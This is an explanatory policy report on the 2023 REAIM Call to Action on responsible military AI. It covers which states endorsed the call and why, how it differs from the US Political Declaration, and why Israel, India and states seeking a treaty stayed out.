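# Which states endorsed the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI

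## The Hague summit and what the Call to Action says

Fifty-seven countries and territories, including the United States and China, endorsed the REAIM Call to Action on military AI, according to a list published by the Dutch government (2023). Business Recorder reported that Israel took part in the summit but did not endorse the call.

REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of intergovernmental summits. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host, and later summits were held in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The Hague summit ended with the Call to Action, a text of 25 numbered points with no legal force. A government endorses it by letting its state be listed as a supporter, without a vote or parliamentary ratification. Newspapers mostly wrote that countries had "signed" the text, which makes it sound like a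 treaty.

### Why the Netherlands called the summit

The summit goes back to an April 2019 motion in the Dutch parliament, *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s*, which called for something much stronger. Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues (2019) argued that new technology was producing weapons cheap enough to spread and deadly enough to count as weapons of mass destruction, and that the existing non-proliferation treaties did not cover them. They wanted the government to work with like-minded countries towards a treaty or other binding rules on making, spreading and using such weapons. The motion does not mention AI.

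Some press reports, including DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023), give the date as 2021. The confusion probably comes from an October 2021 letter, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2021), in which the Dutch foreign minister announced that the government would carry out the 2019 motion by holding an international conference, now on military AI. Two months later, Van Ginneken, Belhaj and colleagues asked the government in *Motie van het lid Van Ginneken c.s* (2021) to argue for a treaty ban on fully autonomous weapons, but ministers had already announced the conference.

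The Dutch government lowered its aim before the summit. In the 2021 letter, the minister no longer promised a treaty, only a concrete step towards agreements on norms within existing international law, and described the conference as a starting point. The minister was also concerned about the country's technological edge and a level playing field for Dutch companies. By July 2022, according to the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), the goal had become a joint international agenda with as many countries as possible, and officials had begun talks with 17 of them about the political outcome. The last letter before the summit, the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023) of 26 January, referred to a final declaration and a first step in setting the agenda. By then, South Korea had agreed to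 co-host.

Before the summit, states were already discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, in slow-moving talks in Geneva. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapon. A group of government experts has met there since 2016. The CCW works by consensus, so one state can block a formal decision. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, the group produced 11 non-binding guiding principles in 2019 but made no significant progress toward a ban, and some began to ask whether the subject should move to a forum without the consensus rule.

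The Dutch ministers did not offer REAIM as that forum, and in the July 2022 letter they ruled out taking decisions on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. The Dutch government's *Call for Proposals* for summit sessions left the matter to "the appropriate fora". The CCW's 128 parties met in November 2026 but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, as Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. They agreed only to further talks. Opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers left it unclear whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

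The Netherlands wanted to broaden the discussion beyond autonomous weapons. Armies also use AI to analyse data, sift intelligence and surveillance material, and support commanders' decisions, and the ministers expected these uses to shape future conflicts as much as weapons would. Software that proposes a target to an officer is not an autonomous weapon as long as the officer decides. A discussion confined to autonomous weapons can therefore miss such software, though it may have a large effect on who dies. Even campaigners for a treaty came to stress these systems. In *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, pointed to reports that Israel had used one in Gaza to suggest human targets.

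### Two tracks

About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries came to The Hague. Most of them saw the public track of panels and workshops, which outside organisations largely ran. Just Security counts about 25 panels. The Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2023), the ministers' 23 June report to parliament on the summit, lists more than 45 break-out sessions on subjects from drone swarms to nuclear command and control. Critics also spoke, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who warned that some autonomous weapons could become systems of mass destruction and said that states must prohibit them.

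The second track was a closed meeting on the second day. Eighty states took part, many at ministerial level. The organisers had not invited Russia. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, compared AI with blinding laser weapons, and the comparison explains a good deal about the text the ministers were about to support. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Hoekstra (2023) recalled that states banned these weapons in 1995, before anyone had deployed them. He said AI had reached a similar moment, but a blinding laser has one purpose, which its name describes, while AI is code and neither good nor evil. The effort therefore had to be "very different from traditional arms control". Hoekstra also admitted that many of the ministers present, himself included, did not know the subject well.

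According to the June letter, the text came out of a year and a half of consultations with a group of countries from all regions, and of conversations with companies, academics and civil society. Stop Killer Robots complained in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023) that the Dutch government presented the Call only at the closing ceremony, so participants could not engage with it. The two accounts are compatible, because governments had settled the wording in advance and most of the 2,000 people at the summit first saw it in finished form.

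### The 25 points

The Dutch government's *REAIM Call to Action* opens with a short preamble. In points 1 to 16, the supporters mostly acknowledge, recognise or stress, for example, that AI may affect international stability, that it may also reduce harm to civilians, and that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" its implications. In point 10, however, they also say that armed forces should have data protection and quality controls in place from the early design phase. The line "Our call to action" introduces points 17 to 25, where the usual verbs are "invite", "encourage", "welcome" and "support". The supporters declare themselves "committed" only to continuing the global dialogue, in point 17.

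Point 6 comes closest to a promise about conduct. The supporters note that AI can shape decisions and add, "we will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". A state that tries to do this and fails has still kept the promise. Point 6 also requires human responsibility rather than human control, so it leaves room for a strike that software selected and nobody checked, provided a human, such as a commander, is accountable for the result. But it covers much more than weapons, since it applies to any military decision made with the help of AI.

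The Call to Action warns in point 8 that a state that adopts AI too slowly may suffer "a military disadvantage", and that one that adopts it too early, without enough research, testing and assurance, may cause unintended harm. It proposes exchanging lessons about reducing risk, but does not specify how much testing is enough or whether a state should hold a system back until that testing is done. The warning about adopting AI too slowly probably made the Call easier for military powers to accept, because a government worried about falling behind can endorse it without slowing down, though this is an inference from the wording.

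In point 12, the supporters reiterate the importance of safeguards and human oversight of AI, "bearing in mind human limitations" of time and capacity. This qualification can be read as a warning that designers and commanders should not rely on approval from a person who has only a few seconds to review a machine's proposal. It can also be read as permission for less oversight wherever machines work faster than people. Nothing else in the Call settles which reading is right. Courthouse News treated the qualification as a caveat and set it beside a remark by the retired German general Jörg Vollmer, who told the summit that the human always has to decide, then added that there are exceptions. The Call does not use the stronger phrase "meaningful human control", which the Dutch ministers had called essential in the debate on autonomous weapons three weeks earlier.

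Point 19 invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI. It is the most practical of the invitations, and it sets no minimum content or deadline. It changed little for some endorsers, since the US Department of Defense had published ethical principles for AI in 2020 and NATO's 30 members had agreed on a common set in 2021. It mainly affects states that had nothing similar, and point 18, on training and shared knowledge, is partly meant to help them.

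The Call to Action does not ban anything. It never uses the word "weapon", so it does not define autonomous weapons, and it does not define military AI either. The task of defining military AI went to a Global Commission, which the Dutch government announced at the summit. States do not have to report on what they do, and no body checks. Human rights experts and academics also said the Call did not address concerns about AI-guided drones, according to the Reuters report in SCMP's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

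A non-binding text can be more specific than the Call to Action. On the same day, the United States presented its own non-binding Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy, which has 12 guidelines. They include legal reviews, senior officials' oversight of high-consequence applications such as weapons, and a public statement by each state of its commitment. The Call has no counterpart to any of these.

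### What a state takes on by endorsing

Endorsing the Call to Action creates no legal obligations, so a state that endorsed it and then did nothing would break no rule. The preamble stresses that armies should use AI in full accordance with international legal obligations, but states have those obligations whether or not they endorse.

A government that endorses the Call to Action makes a political commitment to the effort in point 6 and the dialogue in point 17, and its parliament, its allies or campaigners can quote the text back to it. Just Security calls the text "prudent in terms of commitment" but finds it significant that so many states agreed to keep military AI on the international agenda.

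Point 25 invites "all stakeholders worldwide" to join, and the preamble addresses companies, research institutions and international organisations as well as governments. The Call sets no procedure or closing date for joining. The Dutch government keeps the list of endorsers, but it includes only countries and territories. In their June letter, the ministers treated the list as still open and promised to keep involving countries that had not yet been able to join.

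### The criticism and the reply

Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, complained to Courthouse News that the pledge has no means of enforcement and that it adds language that "further obscures a way toward a legally binding instrument". The second complaint is more serious because drawing governments away from a treaty would do harm, whereas a weak text might not.

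Stop Killer Robots made the same criticism. Its statement mainly attacked the American declaration, but it called both documents "vague and incoherent" and said they worked against the momentum towards a treaty. A week after the summit, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Safe Ground, an Australian group, told Gizmodo that the whole summit was a "missed opportunity".

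Dutch civil society questioned whether the army should be developing these systems at all. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and eight other organisations, including the peace group PAX and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, signed ECNL's *Open letter* (2023), which the researcher-activist Oumaima Hajri initiated. They asked the Dutch government for a moratorium on military AI until it had robust ways of managing the effects on human rights. They also wanted it to work for international law on the subject and to consult the marginalised communities they expected to suffer most. In Waag Futurelab's *Alliance Against Military AI*, one signatory linked the demand to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had wrongly pursued thousands of families for fraud. These objections concern Dutch policy more than the wording of the Call, but the Call warns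 against adopting AI too late and does not answer them.

The organisers never claimed to have produced regulation. In the June letter, the ministers described the Call as an important first step and argued that effective international rules would first require a broad dialogue that included the United States and China. They added that REAIM was not an alternative to the CCW talks, and that the Netherlands still wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* quotes a later defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, as saying in 2024 that the Hague summit had been about "creating shared understanding". There are also reasons not to rely on a treaty. Lauren Sanders of the University of Queensland told Courthouse News that the technology moves fast, that treaties are hard to update, and that much of the technology has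 civilian uses. For example, an AI system built in Japan to sort pastries was later used to identify cancer cells.

It is hard to blame the Call for delay, because the Geneva talks had stalled before February 2023. CNA names the United States and Russia as having weakened the outcome in November 2026, but the United States had long opposed binding rules and Russia took no part in the Hague summit. The criticism that the Call is weak is valid. Stop Killer Robots (2026) repeated it at the third summit, noting that neither of the first two REAIM texts contained binding rules or advised that new ones were necessary.

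The Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) lists as results two UN resolutions on military AI and a report with recommendations from the Global Commission. The Netherlands and South Korea put forward the resolutions in 2024 and 2025, and both passed by large majorities. The second provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The binding rules that the Dutch parliament asked for in 2019 still do not exist.

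## The 57 names on the Dutch list

The Dutch government's published list contains only names, in alphabetical order from Armenia to Zimbabwe. Its title refers to "countries and territories" because 56 of the names are UN member states and the other is Palestine, a UN observer. The table below groups the names by region and uses the everyday names North Macedonia and South Korea where the list has "Northern Macedonia" and "Republic of Korea".

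| Region | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 24 | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| Rest of Europe | 7 | Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, UK |
| Turkey and the South Caucasus | 4 | Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Turkey |
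| North America | 2 | Canada, US |
| Latin America | 3 | Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador |
| Asia and the Pacific | 7 | Australia, China, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea |
| Middle East | 6 | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Yemen |
| Africa | 4 | Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia, Zimbabwe |

### Alliances, regions and rivals

The next table compares the list with four groups of states as they stood in February 2023. The count of nine nuclear-armed states comes from DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* and includes states presumed to have nuclear weapons.

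| Group | On the list | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent members of the UN Security Council | 4 of 5 | Russia |
| European Union | 24 of 27 | Austria, Hungary, Ireland |
| NATO | 27 of 30 | Albania, Hungary, Iceland |
| Nuclear-armed states | 4 of 9 | India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia |

Most of the states on the list are European or allied with the United States. Thirty-one of the 57 belonged to the EU, NATO or both, and Australia, Japan and South Korea are US allies under separate treaties.

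Few states elsewhere endorsed the call. Four of Africa's 54 UN members did, and three of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. Malaysia and Singapore are the only endorsers in Southeast Asia, and there are none in South Asia, Central Asia or the Pacific islands. All six Middle Eastern endorsers are Arab states, and Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are missing. In a June 2023 letter, printed in the Dutch lower house's file *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2023), the Dutch ministers described the endorsers as "regionally diverse". Every large region is represented, but very unevenly.

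Several endorsers are rivals. Armenia and Azerbaijan fought a war in 2020 and clashed again in September 2022, five months before the summit. Greece and Turkey have long-running disputes over the Aegean, and Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. Such states can appear together because an endorser promises nothing to any other endorser in particular. In an arms control treaty, a government usually accepts a limit in exchange for the same limit on its opponent, so it wants to know who else is bound. Endorsers also did not have to recognise everyone else on the list, which may be why the title includes "territories".

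The list also shows little about who controls each country's weapons. Yemen's endorsement presumably came from its internationally recognised government, but at the time the Houthi movement held the capital and had its own drones and missiles.

### Fifty-seven or more than sixty

Many accounts of the summit give a higher number. Hoekstra said on 16 February that "more than 60 countries" had already endorsed the Call (*Speech by Minister Wopke Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit closing event*, 2023). Sterling's Reuters report, *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (2023), gave the same figure. Chinese state television repeated it, crediting Reuters, in *China urges unity of all nations for 'responsible' use of military AI* (CGTN, 2023).

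A legal note for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), dates the published list to 21 February, five days after the speech, and also counts 57 endorsers. Dutch officials later gave a more cautious figure. An internal memo of 21 April, the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken's *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), put support at "more than 50 countries". The ministers used the same phrase in June, with a footnote linking to what they called the current list. Neither document mentions the earlier figure or explains the change.

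Hoekstra most likely gave a provisional count. Some delegations may have indicated support in the room without final approval from their capitals, or officials may have rounded up. Endorsement may also have been confused with attendance, since the caption to the Reuters group photograph refers to representatives of more than 60 countries. A government might instead have withdrawn in the days after the summit, but there is no public record of this. The June letter mentions countries that had "not yet" been able to join, but it does not name them or suggest that any had once been on the list.

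The figure to use is 57, because it is the only one backed by a list of named states. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, published three years later, gives "about sixty", which is a fair rounding. Some reports give 80, which is the number of national delegations at the summit, so at least 23 of those delegations came from states that are not on the list.

A more serious error, found in some online summaries, is that Russia endorsed the Call alongside China. Russia is not on the list, and the organisers did not invite it, because it had invaded Ukraine the year before. Ukraine is not on the list either, and according to Sterling it did not attend. The mistake about Russia may have arisen because the other four permanent members of the Security Council endorsed the Call, and it is easy to assume that Russia did too.

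### How the United States and China could support one text

In their June letter, the Dutch ministers singled out two of the names, the United States and China, as the most important players in the field. Officials wrote in the internal memo that binding agreements on autonomous weapons or other military AI only make sense if enough countries support them. A text that both powers could accept was therefore valuable to the Dutch, even if it required very little.

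The United States held that existing international law is enough and that armies should follow good practice in applying it. The legal note traces this approach from the Pentagon's AI strategy of 2018, through its ethical principles of 2020, to a directive on autonomy in weapons that the Pentagon updated three weeks before the summit. The approach aims to make military AI safer to develop and use, without prohibiting it. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called this "responsible speed" in her speech in The Hague. Sterling gives a blunter account, in which the United States and other powerful countries resisted legal limits because they feared falling behind their rivals.

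China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, led its delegation. SHINE's *China attaches great importance to AI security governance* reports that Tan called for the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI and for developing countries to have a larger say. He cited two position papers that China had submitted to the UN, one on regulating military uses of AI and one on AI ethics. He also said that China opposed both seeking "absolute military advantage and hegemony through AI" and man-made barriers in science and technology. The barriers he had in mind were probably the US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China, imposed four months earlier.

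So each government came with a complaint about the other, or at least about the other's preferred approach. In the reported remarks, Tan set out principles but did not say why China endorsed the Call, so the explanation has to come from comparing the two governments' positions with its text.

The Call to Action required almost no concessions from the United States or China. It creates no legal obligations, which suited Washington. Its commitment to a continuing global dialogue does not name a forum, so China could endorse it and still insist on the UN. In the version the Dutch government published, the preamble describes AI as having "extraordinary potential as an enabling technology" before it turns to the risks. Governments that want access to the technology and governments that want to keep their lead in it can both agree with that. The passages on training and shared knowledge also fit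 Tan's remarks about developing countries. At least one of the two countries would probably have declined to endorse a stronger text, such as one that settled whether to prohibit some weapons or where to negotiate.

*人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (Zhu and Su, 2023), a Tsinghua University report on trends in global AI security governance, also comments on the Hague summit. It argues that the United States and Europe use the writing of "soft rules" to build their own advantage. This objection applies less to the Call to Action than to a text that the United States wrote itself and presented the same day.

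### The American declaration

Jenkins announced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit. It is separate from the Call to Action and has its own list of endorsers, though press reports sometimes conflate the two. Hoekstra treated the declaration as complementary and, in his closing speech, thanked the United States for having "already responded" to the Call. Campaigners for a treaty were much less pleased, and the legal note quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots who called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

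Its 12 guidelines covered all military uses of AI. Under one of them, states should keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment together in 2022, but China had not joined them. The guideline also went further than the updated Pentagon directive, which DefenseScoop noted did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

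No state other than the United States publicly signed the February version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024). American officials negotiated a new text and published it in November 2023, with ten measures instead of 12. Two guidelines were removed from the list. Depp says the nuclear guideline was dropped because many of the governments did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The other was a promise to continue discussing and promoting the practices. It still appears in the final text, among the commitments that follow the ten measures, although Depp describes it as abandoned (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*).

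Some of the changes made the text firmer. Development methods and data sources now have to be transparent to a state's own defence personnel as well as auditable by them. Training should reduce "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use*, points out that under the revision states should also consider how AI could better protect civilians. The other measures include rigorous testing throughout a system's life, clearly defined uses, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Kahn finds no substantial new measures of this kind in the Call to Action.

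The endorsing states also say that they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so. But the declaration is no more binding than the Call, and no outsider checks whether states follow it. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that the auditing measure does not require anyone outside a state's defence establishment to be able to inspect a system. Steene helped to develop the declaration at the Pentagon. They also stress that the declaration reaches far beyond weapons, for example to payroll and promotions. The declaration asks states to minimise only "unintended" bias, partly because an army may want a screening tool to favour air defence officers.

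Human Rights Watch had objected in February to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and challenged the United States to define "appropriate". The revised text did not settle the matter, since six of the ten measures contain "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks defend the flexibility on testing and safeguards by arguing that requirements should rise with the consequences of failure, so a weapon needs more testing and stronger safeguards than an accounting program. That is sensible engineering, but it still leaves each government to judge its own conduct, which was the original objection.

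On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first states to endorse the revised text. Kahn counts 31 and Steene and Jenks count 32, probably because only the second figure includes the United States. On 13 November, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) referred to 45 endorsing states, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 on 22 November. The total was 54 when the endorsers first met in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use* (2024), and 58 by late November that year.

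The Dutch list and the list of states endorsing the American declaration ended up almost the same length, but some of the names differed. Hungary and Ireland endorsed the declaration in its first weeks, and Austria agreed to chair one of its working groups, so all three EU states missing from the Dutch list took part in the American process. Iceland also endorsed the declaration, as did Libya, Malawi and the Dominican Republic, three states that are not on the Dutch list. Norway had endorsed the Call but, as Depp noted in March 2024, had not yet endorsed the declaration.

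China did not join the US-led declaration. Wang, in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*, reports analysts' view that Beijing was more interested in multilateral discussions than in agreeing to limit its military options. This fits China's endorsement of the Call, which offered discussions without imposing limits. The US also wrote the declaration and organized its follow-up meetings, while Tan had asked for the discussions to go through the UN.

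The declaration depended on US attention, which seems to have faded. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn described the declaration's capacity-building work as "previously done" and suggested that REAIM might take over some of it.

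## Who is not on the list, and why

The Dutch list leaves out 137 of the UN's 193 member states. Only 80 states took part in the closed meeting in The Hague, so most of the missing states did not attend, and readers cannot tell from the list alone which states refused.

There was no vote on the Call to Action, so reports that a country "abstained" are imprecise. A state could stay off the Dutch list without giving a reason. At the UN, abstentions are recorded, and governments often explain them. In November 2025, for example, India voted for a UN draft resolution on military AI but abstained on two of its paragraphs. India (2025) then explained that it does not accept obligations under human rights law in armed conflict.

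### Three kinds of absence

The organisers did not invite Russia, which might well have declined anyway. Bharadwaj and Bhatt (2024), in *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, report that Russia opposes any binding instrument on autonomous weapons and regards the Geneva expert group as the only forum for the subject. Although the Call was not binding, it came from outside that group.

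Ukraine did not attend, and Sterling gives no reason. The full-scale war was about to enter its second year, and Ukraine was already using facial recognition and AI-assisted targeting. It endorsed later REAIM texts, so its absence in 2023 was probably not a rejection of the Call to Action.

The remaining group attended but did not endorse. On the day, Courthouse News counted twenty such countries and said their reasons "weren't immediately clear". The published list raises that figure to at least 23. The group includes Israel, India, Brazil, South Africa and the Philippines. Austria did not endorse either, but Just Security does not say outright that it attended.

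Some reports, including one by the technology news site TechSpot, said that all attendees apart from Israel had signed. But The Hindu's *Over 60 nations agree to a joint call to action* (2023) had already reported that India, Brazil and South Africa had not signed when it went to press. The mistake seems to have come from combining two pieces of information. Israel was the only non-signing participant that Reuters had named, and TechSpot put attendance at "over 60 nations", which was also the early figure for endorsers. Because the two figures matched, it looked as if no other attendee had declined to sign.

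### Israel

Israel seems to have given no official reason, at least in English. Ynet (2023), an Israeli news site, wrote that Israel feared such a commitment would put it at a disadvantage against its enemies and preferred not to be bound, but cited no official or document. The Jewish Press (2023) compared the decision with Israel's refusal to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, also without quoting anyone in government, so the motive is the press's inference.

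Fear of disadvantage is a plausible reason for Israel's absence, but it fits the text of the Call poorly. The Call was not binding and even warned against adopting AI too slowly. The United States endorsed it despite its own worries about falling behind rivals. The comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is weaker still, because joining that treaty would oblige Israel to give up any nuclear weapons and admit inspectors, while the Call limits no weapons and provides for no inspections. If fear of disadvantage did play a part, Israel was probably concerned that endorsing a mild text could make it harder to stay out of a stricter one later.

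For a year and a half, Israel appeared to be refusing such commitments generally. After the second summit, Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024) reported that Israel had not endorsed the Call, that summit's Blueprint for Action, or the US-led Political Declaration. Brianna Rosen, who wrote the article, urged American diplomats to bring more countries into the declaration, "particularly allies who may be among the worst abusers of this technology". She did not name Israel in that sentence, but elsewhere described it as a key ally already using AI on the battlefield in Gaza.

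Israel did join the declaration. In a submission to the UN on military AI, it wrote that it had "recently endorsed" the text and looked forward to taking part in future meetings. It added that in December 2024 it had voted for General Assembly resolution 79/239, the first on military AI. Israel wrote the submission for the UN Secretary-General's report *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, dated 5 June 2025. If the Carnegie Council article was right, the endorsement probably came in the nine months before that date.

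In the submission, Israel also accepted that states should review the legality of their military AI, that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, and that a "responsible chain of human command and control" should ensure accountability. Much of this closely follows the American declaration. Israel also wanted the discussion to be incremental and "non-politicized", and it objected to stigmatising a technology that might help armies comply with the laws of war.

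By 2025 Israel had accepted a voluntary text with more specific measures than the Call contains, so it does not reject all norms on military AI. This also weakens Ynet's explanation, though the government may have changed its mind after two years and a war. Israel may have been more comfortable with an initiative led by its closest ally. However, the resolution it voted for came from the Netherlands and South Korea, so it was not avoiding the hosts of REAIM altogether.

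Israel's endorsement of the declaration reveals little about how it uses AI. CENJOWS's *AI in Warfare*, an article from an Indian defence think tank, summarises an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call into Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the reporters that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians early in the Gaza war. They said they spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military has disputed this account. Even if it is accurate, a human approved the strikes, so Israel could still say it had a human chain of command. It could have made a similar argument under the Call, which stresses human oversight and responsibility but does not say how thorough that oversight must be.

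### India

Indian diplomats have spoken at length about military AI since the summit, but mostly about where and how fast states should negotiate. They have not explained why India did not endorse the Call to Action in The Hague, so its reasons have to be inferred from those wider positions.

India wanted to keep the discussion of autonomous weapons in Geneva. Less than three weeks after the summit, its disarmament ambassador, Anupam Ray, called the CCW "the appropriate forum" for it (*Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2023). India had a stake in that forum because it had chaired the expert group in 2017 and 2018, while the group was developing its guiding principles. In December 2023 India voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons because, as Bharadwaj and Bhatt explain, it expected the resolution to duplicate the group's work.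 In June 2026, according to NDTV, another Indian ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, warned more broadly that the growing number of initiatives among limited groups of states carried a "real risk of fragmentation", and said that they should reinforce the established multilateral processes rather than replace them.

REAIM is an initiative of the kind Singh described, so this is probably the best clue to India's thinking, but it is not conclusive. The Call covered far more than autonomous weapons and did not propose moving any negotiations out of Geneva. China endorsed the Call even though it also wanted the UN to take the lead. Ray himself noted that India had taken part in several other initiatives on the responsible use of AI.

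India may also have needed more time. On 10 March, Ray (2023), in *Statement by Ambassador Anupam Ray at Group of Governmental Experts*, said that government agencies had to review proposals on autonomous weapons together, from technical, military, operational and legal perspectives. India would also need to consult businesses and research institutions, and it had a tradition of consulting the public. He said it could not decide "in a compressed time frame". Ray was talking about the Geneva proposals, but a similar review could easily have delayed a decision on the Call.

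Delay is a less convincing explanation as the years pass, since India has not endorsed the later REAIM texts either. The CENJOWS article calls India's approach "wait and watch" and describes the country as a beginner in military AI. In January 2025, the defence and foreign ministries held a three-day seminar on military AI at a defence institute in New Delhi. The programme, MP-IDSA's *India's Approach to AI in Military Domain & Emerging Technologies* (2025), reserved the last day for government personnel and opened it with a session on the "determinants of our position", which suggests that officials were still working out that position two years after the summit in The Hague.

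The same programme refers to safeguarding India's "strategic autonomy" while helping to write norms, and to an opportunity to lead the Global South as an alternative to the "US - China binary". In its *UNSG Submission*, a contribution to the Secretary-General's report, India wanted states to regulate the uses of military AI, not the technology itself. It also wanted any rules to respect national jurisdiction and not to restrict access to technology for development. None of this conflicts with the Call, and point 15 says that developing countries should share in the benefits. India's hesitation therefore probably had more to do with who was writing the norms than with their content. CENJOWS has the same concern but argues that India should join early, because otherwise it may have to seek changes to rules that others have already made, as it did with nuclear agreements.

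Bharadwaj and Bhatt report that India considers a treaty on autonomous weapons premature while states still disagree about what such weapons are, so it was not holding out for a stronger text than the Call. India pointed to the draft convention on terrorism it put before the UN in 1996, which states have never adopted because they cannot agree on a definition of international terrorism. It has instead supported a political declaration based on the Geneva principles. Like the Call, that declaration would be non-binding. India's later objection to human rights law cannot explain why it did not endorse the Call in 2023, because the Call refers only to international law in general.

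### The states that wanted a treaty

Several other absent states did want something stronger. The Call does not ban any weapon or propose a treaty, which gave them a reason not to endorse it. Endorsing it could also have lent support to a softer alternative to binding rules. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* describes a similar divide between states that want binding rules and those that prefer "responsible AI".

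The table compares some states' positions on a treaty with their decisions on the Call.

| State | Position on a treaty on autonomous weapons | On the Dutch list |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Proposed negotiations with Brazil and Chile in 2018 | No |
| Brazil | Joined the 2018 proposal and drafted treaty elements with Chile and Mexico in 2021 | No |
| Chile | Joined both proposals | Yes |
| Mexico | Joined the 2021 proposal | No |
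| South Africa | Sought a complete ban | No |
| Philippines | Supported a binding ban on weapons that attack outside human control | No |
| Pakistan | Proposed a legal instrument in March 2023 | No |
| India | Considered a treaty premature | No |

The Philippines came closest to making the argument in The Hague itself. Its representative at the ministerial meeting, Carlos Sorreta, said that humans must "at all times exert control and judgement over weapons systems", a stronger demand than anything in the Call. He also said that the Philippines was among the states seeking a binding ban. But the official account, the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *PH Calls for More Rules, Human Control at Military AI Summit* (2023), does not mention the Call or give a reason for not endorsing it.

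Costa Rica, which is not on the Dutch list, hosted the Latin American and Caribbean conference on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons a week later, on 23 and 24 February. The conference's call for a binding ban followed the elements that Brazil, Chile and Mexico had presented in Geneva. According to Just Security, the communiqué took no explicit position on responsible AI, although Human Rights Watch saw a stark contrast with the Dutch and American initiatives.

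Nothing in the Call prevented an endorser from also seeking a treaty. Chile had helped to write two treaty proposals and still endorsed the Call. In March 2023 the Ibero-American summit issued a communiqué on autonomous weapons, which the legal note cites among the calls for a binding instrument. Spain and Portugal belong to that group, and both had endorsed the Call a month earlier. The Dutch government itself wanted a ban on some autonomous weapons.

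The explanation therefore fits Austria, Brazil, South Africa and the Philippines, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. A government that supported a treaty may have been less willing to endorse the Call if it saw the Call as a distraction rather than a first step. Just Security left open which view such states would take.

The forum may have mattered as much as the weakness of the text. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* shows that Austria, Brazil, Chile and the Philippines co-authored the draft of resolution 79/239 in 2024. The United States and Britain did too. The resolution, which was not a treaty, mainly affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked states for their views. Brazil was evidently willing to endorse a modest text at the UN. It also had a stake in the Geneva talks, because a Brazilian diplomat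 chaired the expert group in 2023. Austria and the Philippines later endorsed a REAIM text, but Brazil and South Africa are absent even from the 2026 list in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

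## What the same states did in 2024 and 2026

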